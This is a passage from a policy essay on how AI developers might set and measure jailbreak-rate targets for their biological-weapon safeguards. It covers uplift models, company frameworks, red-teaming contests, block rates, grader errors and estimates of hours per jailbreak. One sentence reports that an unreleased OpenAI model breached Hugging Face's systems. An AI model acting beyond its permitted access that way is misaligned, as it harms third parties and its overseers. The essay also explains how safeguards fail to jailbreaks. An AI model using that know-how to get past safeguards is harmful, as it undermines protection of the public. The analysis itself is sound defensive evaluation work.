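Clymer and colleagues also asked how much time a developer would have to react if a universal jailbreak suddenly made its safeguards useless. In their simulation, attempts start at random times and the jailbreak appears at a chosen moment. From then on, everyone continues from their existing progress, but as fast as they would with an unsafeguarded AI. In the worked example, a person who had already put in 300 unaided hours would have a 0.03 percent chance of success. Someone using an unsafeguarded AI would reach the same chance in 30 hours,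 so the person would continue from the 30-hour point on the curve for unsafeguarded AI.

The yearly risk, averaged over many runs, rose after the jailbreak and levelled off at a higher value. With the researchers' inputs, the risk took three months to pass the tolerated threshold. They assumed the developer could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month, so the developer would act in time.

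The three months depend on illustrative inputs, and the researchers call the one month arbitrary. Neither period is a jailbreak rate. The one month limits how long the developer takes to respond, but not how often it has to. A developer could close every jailbreak within a month, see a new one the next day and be exposed for nearly the whole year. The reaction time alone would not reveal this, but the method also requires continuous testing, which should show it as a rise in estimated risk.

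The lag exists only because a novice needs months of help. Clymer and colleagues concede that one month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when. That assumption is doubtful for a jailbreak that makes the news, and if it attracted new attackers, the risk would pass the threshold sooner.

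### The argument around the estimate

An estimate of added harm is only as good as the tests and promises behind it. Clymer and colleagues therefore place it inside a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. The top claim is that the AI doesn't raise risk above the chosen limit. It rests on these narrower ones:

- the AI can exceed the limit only by helping novices along the particular route to harm that the developer studied;
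- the test questions are representative, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones, and the AI behaves in tests as it does in use;
- the red team is more skilled than the average novice attacker, has at least the same resources and earns more by breaking the safeguards;
- the uplift model and the sudden-failure simulation err on the side of caution;
- the estimated risk for the coming month is below the limit, and the developer will correct the deployment within a month if it starts to rise;
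- the safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the AI.

This structure lets a critic attack one claim at a time and shows where the support is weak. The researchers back the red-team claim with practical steps, such as hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and making sure they own no shares in the company. For the claim that the uplift model is cautious, they list "Expert assessment" as the evidence. The first claim also rests on expert assessment, in this case of capability test results. That claim would be hard to defend for a model like Fable 5, because Anthropic worries about state programmes as well as amateurs.

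### Assumptions that are known to be false

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative":

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts happens each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
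5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unsafeguarded AI.
6. They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more.

They don't say which assumptions are false, but the fourth is the hardest to believe. An AI might persuade more people that an attack is feasible, which would raise the number of attempts, or help someone past a step they could never have managed alone, however long they tried. The fifth is also unlikely, since a blocked attacker would probably rephrase the project around the questions that get through. The third matters less because expected harm is an average, so it stays the same if successes come in clusters, though the worst years would be worse.

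A developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic inputs, for instance by assuming more attempts than experts expect. But if every input is pessimistic, the combined estimate may be far too high, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations could be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. They describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and argue that it is still generally better than no model. That is fair if the developer uses the model to see which inputs matter, but the model is a weak basis for defending a precise number.

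### Where the inputs come from

Nobody has good data on how many people attempt biological attacks, because very few are known to have done so. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar calculation for individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He multiplied the number of people with suitable education and money by the chances that they would want to try, succeed in the laboratory, get past practical obstacles and start an epidemic.

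Righetti estimated how long such people persist by combining terrorism case studies with a survey of experts and forecasters. As a sanity check, he also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He estimated that of those who put in one month, about 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making a known virus was 0.8 percent after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. Because the chance more than quadruples between the third and sixth months, the straight line in the worked example understates how much of the risk comes from persistent people.

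Righetti put the yearly chance of such an attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15 percent. He estimated that this would rise to 1.0 percent if AI could coach novices in the laboratory and help them plan an attack, and nobody took countermeasures. His 90 percent range for the second figure is 0.15 to 13 percent, a more than eightyfold difference.

#### What novices managed in a laboratory

At least one large experiment has compared the chance of success with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with safety classifiers switched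 off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

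The main comparison is weak evidence by itself because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 percent, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative, though the researchers chose that analysis after the trial had turned out to be too small.

If the multiplier in the worked example were 1.4 instead of ten, an unsafeguarded AI would add about 150 expected deaths a year, or about 580 with a multiplier of 2.6. Both figures are below the limit of 1,000, so a developer could argue from this trial that it needed no jailbreak target.

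That would be a mistake with today's models, which are more than a year newer. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The participants had at most 156 hours, so the trial can't show how much AI helps someone who works for 1,500 hours. It also supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that such studies may overstate the AI's effect if the tasks are too simple or the laboratory comes ready-made, and understate it if real attackers have more time and determination than the participants.

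Written tests are an even weaker source. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that an AI adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the practical work. They also found company thresholds hard to interpret. In its trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant extra risk, but the internet-only group scored 25 percent, and five times that is 125 percent. Without the scoring rules, outsiders can't tell what such a result would mean.

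#### What experts expect

A developer can also ask experts to estimate the overall risk directly instead of estimating each input separately. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

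The survey's median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4 percent with measures against jailbreaks and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This is mildly encouraging, but the drop can't be attributed to jailbreak resistance alone, because DNA screening would also stop some people who never used an AI.

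*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the laboratory trial's results with predictions that 77 people made before seeing them. The median prediction was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Specialist knowledge of laboratory work evidently doesn't make someone good at guessing what novices can do, although one trial with so few finishers is weak evidence for ranking the groups of forecasters.

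The same people disagreed widely about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, which they defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. After they learned the results, the median fell to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast of outbreak risk then roughly doubled, whereas in the uplift model, risk would rise fivefold if everyone's chance of success did. One reason for the gap may be that the forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which helping novices wouldn't affect. Forecasts of total risk therefore can't simply replace the number of novice attempts multiplied by their chance of success.

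Righetti wrote the risk calculation, which uses the expert survey, and co-authored both the survey and the laboratory trial. These sources are therefore better read as one connected research programme than as separate confirmations.

### How far one wrong input moves the target

With ranges this wide, any one input could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table changes one input of the worked example at a time and keeps the limit at 1,000 expected deaths a year. With the original inputs, the target was a one-off effort of 425 hours or, if each jailbreak stays open for ten days, no more than 1.1 jailbreaks a month.

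| Input changed | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, or deaths per success | No safeguards needed | 1,250 hours, or one jailbreak every 11 months |
| Time each person invests | No safeguards needed | 12,500 hours, or one every 11 months |
| Chance of success with the AI | No safeguards needed | 1,385 hours, or one every 12 months |
| Chance of success without the AI | 493 hours, or 1.0 a month | No safeguards needed |

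A single error can change the target from one jailbreak a month to one a year, or remove the need for a target altogether. The only change that hardly matters is a lower chance of success without the AI. The AI already accounts for nine tenths of the risk in the example, so lowering that chance can add little to the AI's share.

A developer that derives "fewer than one a month" this way should therefore publish the range of rates its inputs allow, along with the inputs where it safely can. If the range runs from ten a month to one a year, the developer has to explain why it chose a figure near the lenient or the strict end. Critics who can see the inputs could dispute a specific one, such as the assumption of ten attempts a year.

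## The thresholds developers have chosen and how they defend them

No major developer appears to have published a jailbreak target derived from a tolerable amount of harm. The closest thing is a forecast by Anthropic, which wrote in May 2025 that it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". In the same document, it called a precise target for its safeguards "difficult to identify". xAI, the developer of Grok, previously published a numerical limit on a different quantity, but its current framework no longer contains it.

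### Why Anthropic declined to set a target

Anthropic argued that nobody had yet shown empirically that AI would help people build and use these weapons, and that there were no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk. It therefore chose its "largely qualitative" reading.

Anthropic also considered two stricter readings of its policy. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other to stop every attempt along the most likely paths. It rejected both because the policy required monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if the defences were never supposed to fail. The policy also called for proportional measures, and Anthropic thought the drawbacks of extreme restrictions would outweigh the benefits.

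These are good reasons not to promise perfection, but they don't rule out a limit such as 36 exposed days a year, which allows for failures and can take costs into account. The lack of statistics is a more serious obstacle, but the missing data are mostly about attackers and the harm they would do. A developer can count the days on which a public jailbreak worked without those data, and Anthropic was willing to forecast that number.

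### Where "1 day out of 5–10" comes from

Anthropic published no calculation behind the forecast. It gave five reasons for expecting such jailbreaks to be rare:

- they are hard to find;
- few people have an incentive to look for them;
- Anthropic is well placed to notice them;
- it can usually fix them quickly;
- each fix tends to strengthen the system against other attacks.

The evidence for the first reason comes mainly from red-teaming. In the public contest, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that kept most of the detail in the model's answers.

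Anthropic tested earlier classifiers in both cases, though. The ones it planned to release were smaller and had to produce fewer false positives, and it warned that they might be easier to break. The 50-hour average also leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it isn't the total effort behind each jailbreak. Turning such results into a monthly rate would require knowing how many hours people spend attacking the released model, which Anthropic did not estimate.

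The argument about incentives is plausible as long as the safeguards cover only a few topics. Most people who enjoy jailbreaking have no interest in pathogens, and scientists can apply for an exemption. But Anthropic has since widened its restrictions on some models to cover research with both good and harmful uses, which gives more people a reason to try to bypass them.

The formula for availability offers a rough check on Anthropic's forecast of 10 to 20 percent. If one new jailbreak appears each month, availability is about 3 percent when each stays open for one day and 28 percent when each stays open for ten days. The forecast corresponds to one jailbreak a month that stays open for about three to seven days, or equally to two a month that each stay open half as long.

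Anthropic usually takes one to ten days to fix a jailbreak after learning of it. If each jailbreak had already circulated for a week by then, it would be open for 8 to 17 days, and the share of the year in which a jailbreak was available would rise to between 23 and 43 percent. Anthropic would probably find a public jailbreak in less than a week. But a single flaw that was harder to fix and stayed open for 60 days would be available for 16 percent of the year.

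In the invented example from the previous section, an availability of 10 to 20 percent would mean about 320 to 650 added deaths a year, which is within the limit of 1,000 but far above the limit of 100. Anthropic points out that jailbreaks that degrade the model's answers would do less harm. Still, nobody can tell whether the situation Anthropic forecasts is acceptable without knowing how much harm the company is willing to accept.

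It is also unclear what would count as a failure. Anthropic thought it would very likely notice if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than it expected, and that it could then "consider costly remediations". The possible responses it listed, such as stronger classifiers and higher bounties, were examples, not commitments. It did commit to investigating and taking corrective action within 30 days if it learned of a change that seriously weakened its argument, but the document does not specify whether an availability of 30 percent would be such a change.

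### Six routes without a number

The forecast covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic explained why it thought each of the six other ways an attacker might get lasting help was unlikely, but it gave no probabilities for them.

An attacker would have to find a private jailbreak well before bounty hunters, testers and people who post jailbreaks online found it. This assumes that these people would eventually find the same method. An unusual method could keep working until offline monitoring catches it, however many other jailbreaks the community reports.

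For an attacker to use a purchased jailbreak, the seller must deal only with people who won't report the method, and the attacker must be one of those few buyers and accept the risk of getting caught during the purchase. Anthropic considers this combination unlikely. The conditions aren't independent, however, because a seller has reason to avoid buyers who would report the method and make it worthless.

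Anthropic relies on vetting, monitoring and security controls to guard against abuse of exemptions and theft of the model's weights. It adds that a thief who wanted to share the model widely would have to do so before Anthropic noticed and shut the copy down. That seems optimistic, since people can keep sharing the files after the original host is gone.

The remaining route is to piece together an answer from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts. A test result would be more convincing than a statement of what the classifiers were designed to do.

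Each judgement is reasonable alone, but small chances of success across six routes can add up. If, for example, each route gave an attacker an independent 3 percent chance of lasting help, the attacker would have about a 17 percent chance that at least one worked. That is about as high as the forecast availability of public jailbreaks. Anthropic's confidence that public jailbreaks dominate the risk therefore depends on the other chances being very small, and the company has not published evidence that would let outsiders check this.

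### What Anthropic promises now

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the document behind its safety commitments. It now publishes roadmaps with safety goals and Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across its deployed models. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, the company says it plans to keep its bioweapon safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its name for its classifier guards. It hopes they will remain robust to persistent misuse, but adds that "we cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers, because attackers keep adapting.

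This is easier to test than the old standard, at least in principle. Anthropic could run the same attacks against the initial and current classifiers, and if more succeeded against the current ones, it would have broken the promise. But it would first have to specify which classifiers count as the initial ones, because the research version that survived 3,000 hours of testing and the smaller version it released in 2025 would set different standards.

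A promise to match old safeguards also protects people less as attackers improve. Anthropic has evidence of such improvement from its own automated red-teaming system. It compared the system with the best human submissions to its bioweapon bounties, using the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks to months.

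It isn't yet clear how many of these attacks would count as universal jailbreaks, though Anthropic has promised a fuller account. An outside attacker may also lack a comparable system. But if an attacker could build one, classifiers as strong as those of 2025 would delay them far less than they delayed human testers that year.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

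OpenAI's own procedure is more precise than its public standard. For each safeguard, staff must choose a way to measure how well it works and set an "efficacy threshold", which is the kind of decision a public target would require. OpenAI hasn't published these thresholds for its biological safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether they concern block rates, hours of red-teaming or something else.

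OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses similar language. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from biological weapons and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't attach a figure to "acceptable". It promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding, and a jailbreak rate would be a natural one to include.

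OpenAI may soon change its standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

In Google DeepMind's announcement of the current, third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe the company's approach as evidence-based. However, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares what four developers disclosed about their biological safeguards and finds almost no information about how robust DeepMind's were. It finds decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, though not a complete safety case from either.

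### xAI's number, and why it wasn't a jailbreak rate

In a comparison of companies' safety policies by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, xAI stood out for its heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before release. xAI developed the biology and chemistry queries with SecureBio, the biosecurity group that Anthropic also consulted.

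xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits that number. The company now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", with a margin of safety. This moves its public standard closer to OpenAI's.

An answer rate is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers. A jailbreak rate is the number of new jailbreak methods people find in a given period. A model could have an answer rate of zero because it refuses every restricted question when asked directly, even though a public jailbreak unlocks all of them.

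Even without a jailbreak, the same answer rate can let an attacker get a few answers or many. Suppose a model answers 4 percent of restricted questions, which would have met xAI's limit. If it always answers the same 4 percent, an attacker with forty questions can expect one or two answers, however often they ask. If it has a 4 percent chance of answering any question on each attempt, twenty attempts at the same question give a 56 percent chance of an answer, and an attacker who keeps trying could get answers to most of the forty.

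xAI does also test models with jailbreaks. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reports that Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers used an internal collection of one-message jailbreak templates. That is useful evidence about known attacks, but it can't show how often people will find new ones. FAR.AI's hundreds of universal jailbreaks were for a different model, Grok 4.5, so they don't contradict xAI's result, but they do suggest caution about inferring jailbreak resistance from a fixed set of templates.

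*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on an earlier version of the policy, calls its thresholds "near-meaningless" and criticizes xAI for not saying whether it had met the limit on restricted queries. The description is a little too strong for the answer rate, since a model that failed even this test would clearly be unsafe. But passing the test is little evidence that a model would resist determined attackers.

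### Four ways to justify a threshold

The companies' arguments rest on four kinds of comparison, and often on several at once.

| Justification | Example | Evidence that the developer had failed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to earlier safeguards | Anthropic promises to match its initial classifiers | The same attacks work better than before | Attackers improve while the standard stays still |
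| Relative to other tools | OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021 | The safeguarded model gives novices much more help | Good trials are slow and expensive |
| Relative to cost | Anthropic rejects disproportionate restrictions | A cheap improvement was available and the developer didn't make it | The remaining risk could still be too high |
| Absolute | xAI set a limit of 1 in 20 answers | A test result is above the limit | The number may be arbitrary or measure the wrong thing |

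A comparison with other tools depends heavily on which tools the developer chooses. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. But when its advisers judge whether those safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. This second baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak protection.

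There is an argument for considering competitors. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind closed models in capability. It argues that even the best safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are available.

Blocking help in one product won't prevent much harm if an attacker can get equally good help elsewhere. But four months matter if a new model is the first to offer a dangerous kind of help, because governments and DNA suppliers could use the time to prepare. And if every developer used the availability of help elsewhere as an excuse to relax its safeguards, together they would make that help available.

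### The cost in blocked biology

Any developer could reduce jailbreaks to almost nothing by refusing to discuss biology. The cost of blocking legitimate work therefore limits how strict a target can reasonably be, and BioTIER gives some idea of that cost. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts, and SecureBio sorted them into groups according to who should get an answer:

- 249 prompts about the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse for everyone;
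- 149 about research that someone could misuse, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers;
- 144 about harmless biology, some of it close to dangerous topics, which a model should always answer.

Across 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent. Results on the 144 harmless prompts varied much less. Many models answered all of them, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75 percent, wrongly refusing about 36. The models that refused the most dangerous prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones too, but most of these mistakes involved questions closely related to dangerous topics.

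Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro provides some evidence that a developer can tighten safeguards with little loss of usefulness. During the three months in which SecureBio finished its study, the model's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 percent after Google added a layer of refusals outside the model, and its answers to harmless prompts didn't get worse. Refusals of dangerous prompts fell for GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 over the same period, so a score from the day of release may soon be out of date.

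These results weaken the claim that stricter safeguards must block a lot of good science. But BioTIER doesn't yet test resistance to jailbreaks, so the claim might still hold for safeguards that must resist them. A safeguard that refuses a plain dangerous question may need to be much stricter to catch the same question in disguise. When Anthropic retrained its classifiers on variations of known attacks, false positives on one set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce this effect by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

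BioTIER also can't measure how many people a safeguard inconveniences, because its prompts aren't a sample of what biologists normally ask. In ordinary use, a safeguard could produce far more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous and a guard wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. The guard would block about 1,000 honest requests for every dangerous request it received. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the dangerous request could do and how easily honest users can get an exemption. Even a model with a perfect BioTIER score would have to refuse the 149 prompts about misusable research when they came from legitimate scientists who hadn't gone through verification.

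Developers can handle the trade-off by measuring both sides together. xAI has publicised a test by the company LatchBio that uses a harmonic mean to combine refusal of dangerous requests with help on routine biology. Under the basic formula, a model that refused every dangerous request but helped with only half of the routine ones would score 67 percent, compared with 75 percent under a simple average. This stops developers from getting a good score by refusing everything. But a gain in usefulness can still offset a drop in safety in the combined score, so a developer with a jailbreak target would do better to publish a separate limit on false positives.

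### The case for refusing a number, and the case against

A developer doesn't fully control its jailbreak rate. If two companies had equally strong safeguards, the more popular one would probably see more jailbreaks because more people would attack it. The count would also rise when a researcher published a new technique. The developer might then have to choose between breaking its promise and blocking many biology requests.

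A company can also commit to a number it can't measure. Anthropic did this in an early version of its policy, which included a sixfold safety buffer for growth in the scale of its models. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed some of its evaluations to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give the confident predictions it needed. It relied on rough predictions instead. A jailbreak target could have the same problem if the developer can't estimate how many jailbreaks it is missing.

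*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in nuclear power, aviation and finance. A developer could object that those industries have long records of failures and AI companies don't. xAI made a similar point in the document that contained its 1-in-20 limit, arguing that AI is harder to manage than aerospace engineering because people can use a model in so many ways.

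These are good arguments against claiming that a figure such as one jailbreak a month keeps the risk at a known level, but much weaker ones against publishing any figure. Anthropic has forecast availability, and OpenAI requires its staff to set thresholds for each safeguard, so both companies already make numerical judgements. A limit can also be useful when its link to deaths is uncertain, as long as it makes clear to everyone when the developer has to act.

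Another episode from Anthropic's history shows how outsiders can check a precise commitment, which they could not do with a promise to be "robust to persistent attempts". The company had promised to evaluate its models every three months, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one could lead to rushed, lower-quality tests. Critics who dislike the change could still see the missed deadline and the new interval, and argue about the explanation.

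Anthropic could turn its own forecast into a commitment of this kind. The company expected public jailbreaks to be available 10 to 20 percent of the time, or about 36 to 73 days a year, so the exposure limit in the sample target is already at the strict end of its forecast. If Anthropic considered that limit too strict, it could promise no more than 73 days and specify in advance which biology requests it would block if it exceeded that number.

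## Testing resistance before release

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends a five-step process for testing safeguards. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. A promise of fewer than one jailbreak a month would satisfy the first step. Gathering the evidence is harder, because the monthly rate can't be observed before release. The developer can only attack its own model, or pay others to attack it, and use the results to estimate how often attackers will succeed after release.

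### What a block rate measures

The easiest test is to send the model a fixed set of harmful prompts and record the percentage that the safeguards stop. Before Anthropic switched on its biological safeguards in May 2025, it disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak methods to make about 10,000 prompts. It dropped any disguise so complicated that even a helpful-only model couldn't answer the question. For 99.7 percent of the prompts, the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer.

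About 30 prompts in 10,000 therefore got through. If each attempt independently had a 0.3 percent chance of success, someone would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. Red-teamers made about 114 attempts an hour in the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on its newer classifiers. At that rate, 230 attempts would take about two hours.

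But attempts aren't independent, and a block rate doesn't show whether the prompts that get through share a method. With 25 questions, 10,000 prompts means 400 versions of each. If one disguise worked on all 25 questions and the other 399 never worked, the block rate would be 99.75 percent, but that disguise would be a perfect universal jailbreak. If the same number of successes were scattered at random, the block rate would be the same, but nobody would have a reliable method. Like the answer rate that xAI once used as a limit, a block rate can't be converted into jailbreaks per month.

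Block rates also vary a lot with the choice of prompts. The same classifiers blocked 64.6 percent of WMDP and 72.3 percent of the Virology Capabilities Test, two public question sets, but 100 percent of the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. The low figures aren't alarming, because the makers of the public sets left out the most dangerous material. A harder set consisted of attacks that had extracted at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer from an early version. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 percent of these attacks and an older system blocked 93.1 percent, yet red-teamers had spent thousands of hours on that older system without finding a universal jailbreak.

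Block rates are still good for comparing two versions of a safeguard on the same prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts worked on a model without classifiers and 4.4 percent worked with them. A developer can rerun such a test after every change, but it risks tuning its safeguards to the test. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this and argue that developers also need people to attack the safeguards regularly.

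### Setting up an attack by people

In a human red-teaming test, the developer asks people to find a method that gets the model to answer every question on a list of forbidden ones. The choice of questions matters because some are much easier to jailbreak than others. Anthropic used ten questions in its first large study and eight in later ones, so few that attackers could tailor a method to them. For a later programme it replaced four of the eight and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions.

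FAR.AI used a longer list for its public leaderboard, with 72 questions for each of five domains, including biology (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Half are technical requests that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half make the harmful purpose obvious. Two outside experts rated each technical question on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was and whether someone could reword it to sound innocent.

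Testers also need a reason to try hard. In its first study, Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and 183 of the people it invited actively took part over two months. On the third day of its week-long public contest in 2025, it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Later programmes paid up to $35,000. Anthropic also moved reward money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones and added a 5 percent bonus for each additional answer with at least three quarters of the full detail, which encourages testers to continue past the pass mark.

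Testers should attack the whole product, not just the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

#### Errors in grading

Thousands of attempts are too many for people to grade, so developers use language models to grade them against a rubric. In the 2025 contest, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on one question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for only 0.26 percent of all submissions, so the refusals probably had little effect.

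FAR.AI's grading errors are more serious. Its staff labelled 600 answers by hand and compared their labels with the automatic grades. The automatic grader counted only 2.3 percent of failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6 percent of real successes overall and about a third of those in biology. At the biology error rate, a method that worked on every biology question would score about 67 percent on average, below FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold.

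Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that the comparison between models still holds. Missed jailbreaks can't affect all methods equally, because the same grader found ten universal biological jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, a developer that uses an automatic grader to show it has met a target should have biologists check the near misses.

#### Recording the time

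Developers can ask testers how long they worked or estimate it from the times of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues did both, estimating total effort from activity logs divided into five-minute blocks and using testers' own figures for how long each successful jailbreak took. Logs miss the time people spend thinking or preparing an attack elsewhere, and testers may misremember their hours. When counting attempts, Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose requests the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, since those people may have joined to get free use of the model.

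### Fifty hours or 925

Anthropic estimates that participants in the 2025 contest spent about 3,700 hours in total, across more than 300,000 chats. Four people passed all eight questions, which works out to about 925 hours per success. Those four averaged 50 hours each, but that average is a poor estimate of the time a jailbreak takes because it leaves out the roughly 3,500 hours spent by everyone who didn't pass.

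To predict how often jailbreaks will appear, the developer should divide the total hours spent by all attackers, including those who failed, by the number of jailbreaks found. Suppose 100 people each attack a model until they succeed or reach 50 hours, and every hour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a jailbreak. Together they will spend almost 4,900 hours and find about five jailbreaks, which gives the correct figure of about 1,000 hours per jailbreak. The successful attackers will have taken only about 25 hours on average, because nobody had more than 50. If everyone had 100 hours instead, that average would rise to about 49, although the model would be just as hard to break.

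The winners' average measures how long a capable attacker works before succeeding. It can help in setting a bounty, but it makes the bounty look more generous than it is. Anthropic calculated $520 an hour for its top reward by assuming 50 hours of work. At the contest's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the average entrant could expect about $7 an hour from the same reward. Skilled people can expect more, but they also have better-paid alternatives.

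The figure of 925 hours comes from counting all four winners as successes, although only one had a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, another team's was borderline, and the remaining two passed with several separate jailbreaks. The contest therefore produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, or one per 1,850 hours if the borderline one counts.

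The total of 3,700 hours may also be too low. Anthropic and HackerOne both give 339 as the number of participants, but Anthropic's results show that 339 is also the number who passed the first question. Some people presumably tried it and failed, and it isn't clear whether the total includes their hours.

Finally, the hourly chance of success wasn't constant. The average participant spent about 11 hours, but every winner needed at least 33, and nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Ten people trying for 100 hours each are probably much more dangerous than 100 people trying for ten hours each, even though the total is the same. So 925 is a reasonable estimate only for a crowd that resembles the contestants.

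### From hours to a monthly rate

Once a developer has an estimate of hours per success, the conversion to a monthly rate is simple:

jailbreaks per month = attack hours per month ÷ hours per success

If people spend 1,000 hours a month attacking a model and each success takes 1,000 hours, one new jailbreak will appear each month on average. At the contest's 925 hours per success, the rate is 1.1 a month. Counting only the one clearly universal jailbreak gives one every 3.7 months. The winners' 50 hours would give 20 a month.

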